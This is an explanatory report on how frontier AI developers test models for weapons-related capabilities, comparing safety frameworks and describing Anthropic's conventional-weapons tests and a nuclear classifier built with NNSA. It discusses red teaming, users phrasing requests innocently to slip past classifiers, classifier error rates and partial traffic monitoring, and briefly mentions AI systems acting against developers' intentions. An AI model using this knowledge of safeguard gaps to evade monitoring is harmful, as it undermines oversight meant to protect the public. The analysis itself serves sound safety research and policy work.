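# Conventional, autonomous and novel weapons in frontier AI risk assessment

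## How developers test for dangerous capabilities, and what counts as a military one

A dangerous-capability assessment is a set of tests an AI developer uses to try to learn whether one of its models could help someone cause severe harm. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these assessments on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, usually before release. In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies that commit them to these assessments. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do.

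Most of this testing concerns biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Far less of it covers the weapons that armies and insurgents use every day, such as firearms, explosives, missiles and armed drones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own tests in this area in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), cybersecurity and biology are among the best-studied misuse risks, although most modern conflict takes place outside those domains.

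### From threat scenario to safeguard

An assessment starts with threat modelling, in which the developer's staff and outside experts work out who might misuse a model, how, and with what result. Each case they work out is called a threat scenario, and it determines which tests the developer runs. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further review.

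In an invented example, a developer fears that its model could help a few people with no engineering training shut down a city's water pumps. Engineers who run such plants say that the hard part is understanding the pumps' control software, so the developer builds a mock plant to test that step. It also sets a threshold in advance. The model will need stronger protection if untrained people succeed much more often with it than without it. Eighty volunteers then try the task, all with a search engine and half with the model as well. Four of the forty without the model succeed, compared with seventeen of the forty with it. This crosses the threshold, so the developer has to act before release. It might add a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, to block requests about pump controls. It might also tighten security around the model's files to prevent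 anyone from stealing a copy and running it without the classifier.

Few developers start with an eighty-person trial. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an AI industry body, describes cheaper steps that can come first. A developer can compare the new model with an older one it already considers safe, and may stop testing if the new model is consistently weaker on the relevant questions. Otherwise, it can test for a bottleneck, which is a skill the attacker can't succeed without (in the example, reading the control software). Simulating the whole attack makes most sense when no bottleneck remains.

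Developers sometimes add safeguards even when tests don't clearly show that a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025, several companies released models with heightened protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of AI risks.

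Developers don't test for scenarios that nobody has written down, so they never get uncertain results to act on. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework addressed this by requiring the company to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its testing "represents a substantial amount of risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that quotes the passage, gave Anthropic 25% for how precisely it had defined its risk-modelling method, in part because the framework did not explain how the company would make that case.

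### Uplift and the ways of measuring it

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than with the other means they have. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

How much uplift a model gives depends on what "other means" includes. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, before chatbots were common. A real attacker in 2026 also has other chatbots, including open-weight models, whose parameters are public and which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. A new model may therefore give a great deal of uplift over the 2021 baseline but almost none over a free model of nearly the same quality.

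Organisations in the field also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Anthropic's investigators use it for the extra harm that a real offender caused with AI, which they judge by speed, scale and depth. Two reports of "uplift" may therefore describe different quantities.

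Developers gather evidence about uplift in three ways, though only trials with people measure it directly.

Automated tests give the model questions or simulated tasks and score its output. They are quick and allow comparison between models, but they do not test what a person can do with the model's help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but that score did not show whether a beginner using o3 could grow anything in a dish. Anthropic's weapons tests are also automated, and the company states that they do not measure uplift directly.

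In expert probing, or red teaming, a specialist questions the model interactively. The specialist can follow up a partly useful answer, look for ways around the safeguards and notice dangers that no question set covers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks by this back-and-forth and by its use in exploring new risks. But the results depend on who did the probing, which makes them hard to compare.

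Trials compare people with and without the model, as in the water-pump example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on hands-on dual-use biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes in either group the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a plausible range from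 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

AI probably helped much more with thinking and writing than with manual work. If the same holds for conventional weapons, AI should help more with writing the software that steers a drone, which resembles Zhang's tasks, than with machining the drone's parts, which resembles the laboratory work. The exact figures are not a reliable guide to current models, which are far stronger than the 2025 models used in both studies.

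Trials are also slow. According to METR, the laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. Each trial covers only one scenario. A study of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define. Published results vary widely even within one field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One found no significant uplift among 15 red-team cells, and another reported a 2.53-fold gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

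### Testing, banning and investigating

Developers deal with dangerous uses in three separate places, and public discussion often runs them together.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the developer's models. In threat investigation, staff look for misuse that has already happened on the platform.

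A usage policy can cover weapons that a safety framework omits. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks does not list conventional weapons among the threats they covered, though companies have since replaced some of those versions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to design, produce or test weapons and explosives of any kind, to write software for targeting or fire control, or to mount weapons on drones. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such policies. A company can impose such a ban without testing how well its model could help with weapons.

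Enforcement depends on monitoring. Anthropic's staff can warn a customer or slow, suspend or close the account, and automated safeguards can block some answers. Investigators' findings are a different kind of evidence from test scores because they concern real people with real aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including conventional weapons development, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company described weapons software as a new genre of abuse. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such misuse is, and they leave out anyone the investigators failed to catch.

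Anthropic built new classifiers for conventional weapons after its investigators found misuse, rather than following the textbook order, in which a developer adds a safeguard after a test reveals a capability.

Dual use complicates all of this work. A technology or skill is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and harmful ones. Code that keeps a camera drone on a moving cyclist has much in common with code that keeps an armed drone on a moving car. Someone who works out where a photograph was taken may be a journalist checking a claim or an agent hunting a dissident. Anthropic concedes that dual use will make its weapons classifiers imperfect. It also observes that openly malicious requests about biology are often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since careful users phrase each request to look innocent.

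### The military terms

Conventional weapons are those outside the CBRN group: firearms, explosives, missiles and armed drones, together with the systems that aim and control them. "Conventional" refers to the type of weapon, not how advanced it is, so a drone that steers itself by machine vision is still conventional.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in its *Frequently asked questions* as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The ICRC explains in a paper on the law that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will come. A drone that flies itself the last few hundred metres towards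 a vehicle its operator has chosen is therefore not autonomous in this sense. It runs on guidance software, which is code that steers a drone or missile.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks military options while a human formally decides. The ICRC warns that people rely too heavily on the output of such systems, so the human may have less influence over the decision than the formal arrangement suggests.

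All of these fit somewhere along the "kill chain", the armed forces' name for the steps of an attack. General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recalls. Others later added "engage" and "assess". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the six steps, which a mobile missile launcher can illustrate:

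- **Find:** a sensor detects a vehicle that might be a launcher.
- **Fix:** analysts confirm what it is and establish its position precisely enough for an attack.
- **Track:** sensors follow it as it moves. If they lose it, the analysts may have to start again.
- **Target:** staff choose a weapon and the effect they want, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law of war and the list of forbidden targets, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
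- **Engage:** the commander's order goes to the weapon's operator, who attacks.
- **Assess:** sensors examine the result, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

"Targeting" in the wider sense means finding, identifying and locating a person or object, which mainly covers the first three steps. The step named "target" is largely about choosing a target and getting permission to attack it. Decision-support systems can be used at any point before the attack. An autonomous weapon selects and engages a target without a human approving that particular target. Anthropic's tests covered finding people and fixing their location, and the software that guides a drone to its target.

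### Who gets the help

Developers aim to keep their models from helping anyone with biological weapons. Conventional weapons are different, because states buy and use them lawfully, and the same ability in a model can be a danger or a product depending on who has it. This raises four questions, and evidence on one is often of little use in answering the others.

One question is whether a model helps non-state groups, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, do what they could not do before. Uplift trials with novices suit this question because these groups lack expertise, which the model may supply. Materials and manufacturing equipment remain obstacles.

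Measuring help to hostile states requires a different test. A state already has engineers and intelligence analysts, but fewer than it would like. A model that does an analyst's work in minutes increases the amount of analysis the state can do without teaching anyone anything new, so a trial with beginners would miss the effect. The relevant measures are speed, cost and the quantity of work.

When a model helps its developer's own government, the main issue is which uses are permitted, more than what the model can do. Anthropic's usage policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if the company judges the safeguards adequate. People disagree about how much say a developer should keep over the use of its models after signing, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War had a public dispute.

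The last question is whether a model is reliable enough to use in a weapon system or a military headquarters. The ICRC is concerned that AI systems are especially prone to fail when an opponent is trying to deceive them, which is normal in war. Tests for misuse do not answer this question, and sometimes a result that is reassuring about misuse is worrying about reliability. For example, a model that guides a simulated drone badly may be less useful to terrorists but more dangerous to soldiers who depend on it.

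## Which weapons the developers' safety frameworks name

Seven large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) all list chemical and biological weapons in their safety frameworks. None of them is known to set a threshold for firearms, explosives, missiles or armed drones. Some of the seven set a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI mentions these weapons without setting one, and Anthropic has dropped them from its framework.

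Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk and can be released. A model that was very good at steering armed drones but reached none of those levels would therefore pass, though Google's other policies might still stop its release.

### Seven developers compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs the company's release decisions, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) released the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the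 second version of a policy formerly called the Frontier AI Framework.

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have revised their policies since. Twenty companies had promised a framework under an international agreement reached in Seoul in 2024. METR compared twelve of them, including Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer.

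In the table, "threshold" means the company has set a capability level that covers that kind of weapon. "Mentioned" means the company names the weapon but has not set a capability level for it, and "no" means the weapon is not among the risks the company lists.

| Developer | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | Radiological | Explosive | Conventional | Autonomous | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
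| Anthropic | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No | Mentioned, as "weapons development" | No | Threshold, chemical and biological only |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Threshold | Threshold | Mentioned | Mentioned | No | No | No | Threshold, chemical and biological only |
| OpenAI, Governance | Threshold | Threshold | Mentioned | Mentioned | No | No | No | Threshold, chemical and biological only |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No | No |
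| Meta | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No | No | No | Threshold, biological only |
| Microsoft (from METR) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No | Threshold, CBRN only |
| Amazon (from METR) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No | No |
| xAI (from METR) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | No | No | No | No |

xAI gets a label of its own because it sets numerical thresholds for "malicious use", a heading that takes in CBRN and cyber weapons, and METR does not break those thresholds down by weapon.

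Anthropic's list has become shorter. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, the lower weapons threshold applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use any CBRN weapon. A higher threshold, which Anthropic (2026) dates to March 2025 in its version history, applied to a model that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In version 3.4 both weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the abbreviation CBRN appears only in the changelog. The change almost certainly came with the complete rewrite of February 2026, since it isn't in any later changelog entry. Anthropic does not explain the change in the policy. It may have decided that nuclear risk is better handled with the US government, but that is a guess.

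The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to when a model reaches a threshold. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for known chemical and biological weapons is still fairly concrete. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including classifiers and controls against model theft.

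One phrase in Anthropic's policy could cover conventional arms. The policy gives "weapons development" as an example of a field in which automated research could upset the balance of power between states, alongside energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic limits its evaluations of automated research to AI research, so the phrase comes with no weapons test and no level that a model could reach by being good at weapons work.

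OpenAI's two documents differ more in their headings than in their thresholds. The Preparedness Framework puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a "research category", meaning that OpenAI studies the threat but does not yet measure models against a set level, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The Governance Framework has a heading for all of CBRN, but the two upper tiers beneath it, where a model gives real help, describe only chemical and biological threats.

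Google DeepMind instead sets one threshold for all four types of CBRN weapon. A model reaches it if, in "reference scenarios", it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company does not publish the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involve nuclear or radiological weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower level for CBRN attacks that would do "significant but not severe" harm, but it gives no figures for "significant" or "severe".

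Each threshold combines a type of weapon with a type of person, usually an amateur. Anthropic describes people with an undergraduate science degree or similar, OpenAI describes "novices" with a basic technical background, and Meta's first group has low or moderate skill. The higher thresholds, for novel agents, involve experts or well-funded teams. This pattern would fit a novice bomb-maker but not an army, because an army already has experts.

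"Autonomous" appears often in these documents, where it refers to AI systems that act without supervision, for example by copying themselves to other computers or carrying out a long cyberattack. It does not refer to autonomous weapons, so a company can have a detailed section on autonomy that doesn't cover drones that pick their own targets.

### How much the developers agree

Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the closest thing to an industry account of what the frameworks cover. It surveys the frameworks of the forum's members (at the time Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and finds an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Every member covered at least two of them.

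METR looked at twice as many companies and found that the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its list is close to the forum's, but has "biological" where the forum's has "CBRN". By a count of METR's entries, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological weapons in some form, nine covered chemical weapons, and only six covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's was one of the six, but it has since dropped them. "CBRN" therefore overstates the agreement, which is strongest on biological weapons, with chemical weapons not far behind.

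A framework can name a weapon without setting a capability threshold for it. NVIDIA's, for example, lists CBRN as a possible risk but has no capability thresholds. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

This consensus is also limited as evidence, because the forum describes what its members chose to include. Their choices are good evidence of what they worry about and some evidence of what their experts consider dangerous, but they provide little evidence about domains that nobody examined closely enough to reject.

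### How a risk gets onto the list

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must add to the danger beyond what a search engine would. The harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, even if an unlikely one. The harm must also be sudden or hard to reverse, leaving no time to react after the first signs.

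OpenAI and Meta select risks using very similar formal criteria. Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could bring about the same outcome today, on the same scale and at the same cost, without general-purpose AI. OpenAI, which credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence, uses almost the same four criteria and adds a fifth, that it must be possible to build a test that closely tracks the danger. OpenAI measures every major release against a risk only if the risk meets all five.

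A risk must pass every test to be listed. An attack method that is deadly, fast and easy to measure still stays off the list if people could already carry it out using publicly available information.

The companies set the bar for severity at very different heights:

- Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".
- In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
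- The Frontier Model Forum speaks of severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions. It notes that the British government's risk register calls an event catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths.
- In its Governance Framework, which follows legal definitions, OpenAI counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

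So one company uses two minimum thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 20 in deaths and at least 100 in money.

The companies also measure added help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft uses what is available now, including open-weight models. One reason to update the baseline as the market changes is that a company gains little by withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere. But updating it can also lead to what the forum calls "risk creep". If ten models in a row each add a little to what an attacker can do, none of them may reach the threshold for concern, although the tenth leaves the attacker much better equipped than the first did.

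Developers can add new domains to their frameworks. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other areas of significant or severe risk, and Meta holds workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. The forum says some developers also study how people use their models after release. Anthropic's investigators found its conventional-weapons cases this way, so such studies can at least identify possible new domains.

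### Reasons for leaving a risk out

None of these developers publishes a reason specifically for leaving out conventional weapons. They give general reasons for keeping their frameworks narrow and sometimes explain why they moved another risk elsewhere. Everything that follows about conventional weapons is therefore inferred from their statements on other subjects.

**Severity** is the reason the developers state most plainly. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A shooting or a single bombing presumably falls below that threshold, which would explain why the Preparedness Framework omits explosives. It does not explain why the Governance Framework also omits them, since the threshold there is 50 deaths and a large bomb in a crowded building can kill more people than that. Google DeepMind's new lower level for CBRN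 also shows that a company can go below its own threshold if it thinks the subject warrants it.

The severity argument is harder to apply to wars. Conventional weapons kill thousands of people in a war, but over many attacks, and the frameworks mostly cover a single terrible event or a short chain of them. The published definitions don't make clear whether a year of slightly better drone strikes counts as a "severe harm".

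**Little added help.** OpenAI and Meta both give this reason in their "net new" test. The test probably excludes firearms and simple explosives, which are old technologies with a large public literature. The reason is less convincing for guidance software or for locating someone from a few photographs. A small group may have no one who can write such software or find people this way, and a model can do much of the work itself instead of explaining how. As an example of heightened risk, the Frontier Model Forum describes low-skilled people making chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could make before. An armed group that gained a state's ability to guide drones would be quite similar.

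OpenAI cites the difficulty of measurement as part of its case for keeping nuclear weapons in the research category. Anthropic gives a version of this reason for automated research, saying it will test only AI research because that field suits current models and is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Of the stated reasons, this comes closest to applying to conventional weapons, since weapons development is one of the fields Anthropic sets aside. But it concerns the automation of whole research teams, so it does not explain why a company would leave out help for one person with a drone. Anthropic's tests of September 2026 suggest that at least some of that help can be measured.

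The frameworks focus on harms that are immediate or irreversible. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and handles those through its other safety processes. A bombing clearly fits the frameworks' focus, but a slow shift in military power between two countries might not, although its effects could be larger.

Anthropic says that its usage policy and societal impacts research address concerns outside its safety framework, which it wants to limit to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make similar statements about their wider safety work. Since Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons work in some detail, coverage by other rules is probably the best explanation for the weapons missing from the frameworks, though it does not show that those rules are adequate.

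These reasons leave room for judgement, and developers have classified persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate large numbers of people, in different ways. OpenAI tracked this risk until 2025, when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. It said that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society, and it pointed instead to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind now has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. OpenAI also listed harmful manipulation in its Governance Framework of May 2026, while still arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

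Political disagreement may be another reason, though no company states it in this context. The Frontier Model Forum observes that governments generally recognise the risks in these frameworks as risks, and that international law already covers some of them. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should have a biological weapon, but most governments buy missiles and they disagree about who should have them. A company that set a threshold for help with missiles would have to decide whose missiles it meant, which is a political question as much as a technical one. This probably played some part, but that too is inference.

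### Anthropic's August report and September tests

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the company's criteria for choosing which threats to assess. It must cover the threats for which the policy sets thresholds, and the company may add others.

The August 2026 report covers little more than that minimum. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes three subjects in the 186-page report: AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The company's report covers its models as of 15 July 2026, about two months before Anthropic published its tests of conventional weapons.

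Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic does not list cyberattacks among the main threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. He also worries that a company which picks out three threats will come to treat them as the only ones. Nearly every other developer lists cyberattacks, and the forum counts them among its three areas of consensus. If even they do not meet Anthropic's threshold, targeting and drone software were unlikely to meet it.

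Version 3.4 of the policy sets no threshold for the September tests of skill at finding people and guiding drones, so no score on them could trigger stronger safeguards under the policy. If Anthropic uses a cut-off for these tests, it is not in the policy.

Anthropic has set no threshold for conventional weapons, and how much this matters depends on how literally one takes thresholds. Mowshowitz no longer takes them literally. He expects a leading company to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it has crossed no formal threshold, and to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model crosses. Anthropic's new classifiers for conventional weapons fit the first prediction, since the company built them without a threshold. Mowshowitz still wants companies to honour the thresholds they have set, because a threshold is meant to settle the response before the company has a release it might rush. Without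 a threshold for conventional weapons, an outsider who reads the September scores cannot tell what result Anthropic would have considered too high.

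## The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US government

The US government began testing Anthropic's models on nuclear weapons in April 2024. Anthropic did not disclose the results of the first tests, though its scores for targeting and drone software are public. It has described a classifier that came out of the nuclear work, which separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones and has been in use since August 2025. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

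### Why a company cannot run these tests alone

The United States has treated nuclear weapons knowledge as a special kind of secret since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts how Congress revised the Act in 1954 to bring private companies into nuclear power. The government still kept control of the information. Under the Act, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or on producing the uranium and plutonium for them, are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them.

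Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data are secret from the moment anyone produces them, even someone who has never worked for the government. Lawyers call them "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no security clearance. A judge blocked the article for a time, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on how far the principle reaches. On a plain reading, the principle would probably cover a weapon design that a language model derived independently.

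A company that wants to test what its model knows about nuclear weapons first needs a way to check the answers. In biology, a developer can hire virologists to write hard questions and mark the answers. The people who could do the same for nuclear weapons hold security clearances and are not allowed to share what they know with colleagues who lack them. Even marking answers right or wrong would reveal secret information, because the company would learn which of its model's many guesses was correct. Anthropic's staff can therefore read what Claude writes about a bomb without knowing whether it is dangerous.

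Civilian nuclear technology makes it harder for the classifier to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that power plants and weapons rely on much the same knowledge and materials, which is why export controls cover both. A safeguard that blocked every question about enrichment or reactor physics would shut out students and engineers along with the few people seeking a weapon.

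### From secret tests to a working classifier

NNSA staff red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025.

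After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard. Anthropic gives the fullest account of this work. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and turn it into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter.

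The list avoided the problem of the answer key, because a classifier can detect attempts to design a weapon without checking whether the answers the user receives are correct. But Anthropic's staff have to take the list on trust. Some of the most telling signs may be secret, in which case NNSA would have had to leave them out.

Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier. NNSA could not share secret material, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

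In the reported test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It was right on 96.2% of all prompts, which Anthropic's announcement gives as "96% accuracy". Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy somewhat.

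At the time of the announcement, the classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic calls it an experimental addition to its safeguards.

### What 96% accuracy means for millions of conversations

The usefulness of a classifier with 96% accuracy depends on how rare the dangerous conversations are. In a hypothetical example, people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are concerning. A classifier that is right 96% of the time on both concerning and harmless conversations would find 96 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag about 400,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged conversation in 4,200 would be a real problem, so investigators would spend nearly all their time on innocent people. This is known as the base-rate problem. When a classifier looks for something very rare, a small error rate on everything else produces far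 more false alarms than true ones.

Anthropic's classifier did much better than that on false alarms, since all its errors in the test were missed prompts. At the reported rates, it would find about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations and raise no false alarms.

However, the test was too small to establish a false-alarm rate of zero. The three percentages and FedScoop's count imply that about 230 of the prompts were concerning and only about 85 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless nuclear conversations would still flag none of 85 about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a rate of that size.

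Even so, a 3.5% false positive rate would produce far fewer false alarms than the first illustration suggests, because most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear technology and the classifier presumably flags almost none of those. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations are about nuclear subjects, including the 100 concerning ones, a 3.5% rate gives about 350 false alarms, which a small team could read.

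| For 10 million conversations, 100 of them concerning | True alarms | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 96% of the time on both kinds | 96 | 4 | About 400,000 |
| Anthropic's reported test rates | About 95 | About 5 | 0 |
| Same detection rate, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless nuclear conversations | About 95 | About 5 | About 350 |

During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step, hierarchical summarization, in which another tool reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The company does not give the number of flags or the share that were false, so outsiders cannot replace the invented figures above with real ones.

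There is less evidence that the classifier detects concerning prompts in real use. During routine tests, Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it identified those prompts. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts because the red teamers weren't writing for the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't report a success rate for this test or mention catching anyone who was really trying to make a weapon.

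The share of conversations monitored may matter more than the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier monitored one conversation in ten, it would find at most nine or ten of the 100 concerning ones, however accurate it was. Anthropic has not published the actual share. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* described it at launch as "a limited amount" of traffic.

### Did the models have any nuclear secrets to give away?

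Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anything. According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf regards the company's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is moot.

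Khlaaf is probably right about the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and the company says it does not collect password-protected pages. Restricted Data sometimes leaks, but a model trained this way would have at most fragments of it.

The harder part of the argument is showing that a model without nuclear secrets can't give dangerous help. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from public literature, to learn how easily another country could do it. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. The physicists were well trained, and a model would need comparable skill at reasoning from public physics, but the experiment shows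 that the secrets are not strictly necessary. A weapons programme also involves much ordinary engineering, which a model could speed up without revealing anything secret.

There is no public information on how skilled current models are in this area. The September 2026 system card reports improved mathematical and scientific reasoning. But in its biology and chemistry tests, Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of an order of magnitude and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, mistakes that an inexperienced user might not catch. If the model has the same weaknesses in nuclear work, it would be unreliable for beginners but possibly useful to people who can check its answers. Khlaaf's criticism was therefore stronger against the models of 2024, which NNSA first tested, than it is against those of late 2026.

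Anthropic comes closest to answering this in its original reasons for the project. The company argues that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge, and it wanted to monitor for that risk as well as assess it. This argument for precaution doesn't depend on any existing model being able to help build a bomb. It is reasonable if the classifier costs little and rarely blocks legitimate work. A classifier can also show that somebody is trying to build a weapon, which is worth knowing even if the model gives them nothing useful.

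Even as a precaution, the classifier is still open to the complaint that it is safety theatre. Anthropic published its detection rate but no finding about how dangerous Claude's nuclear knowledge is, and a reader could easily take the rate as evidence of danger. The 94.8% detection rate would be the same whether Claude knew how to build a warhead or knew only what is in a school textbook.

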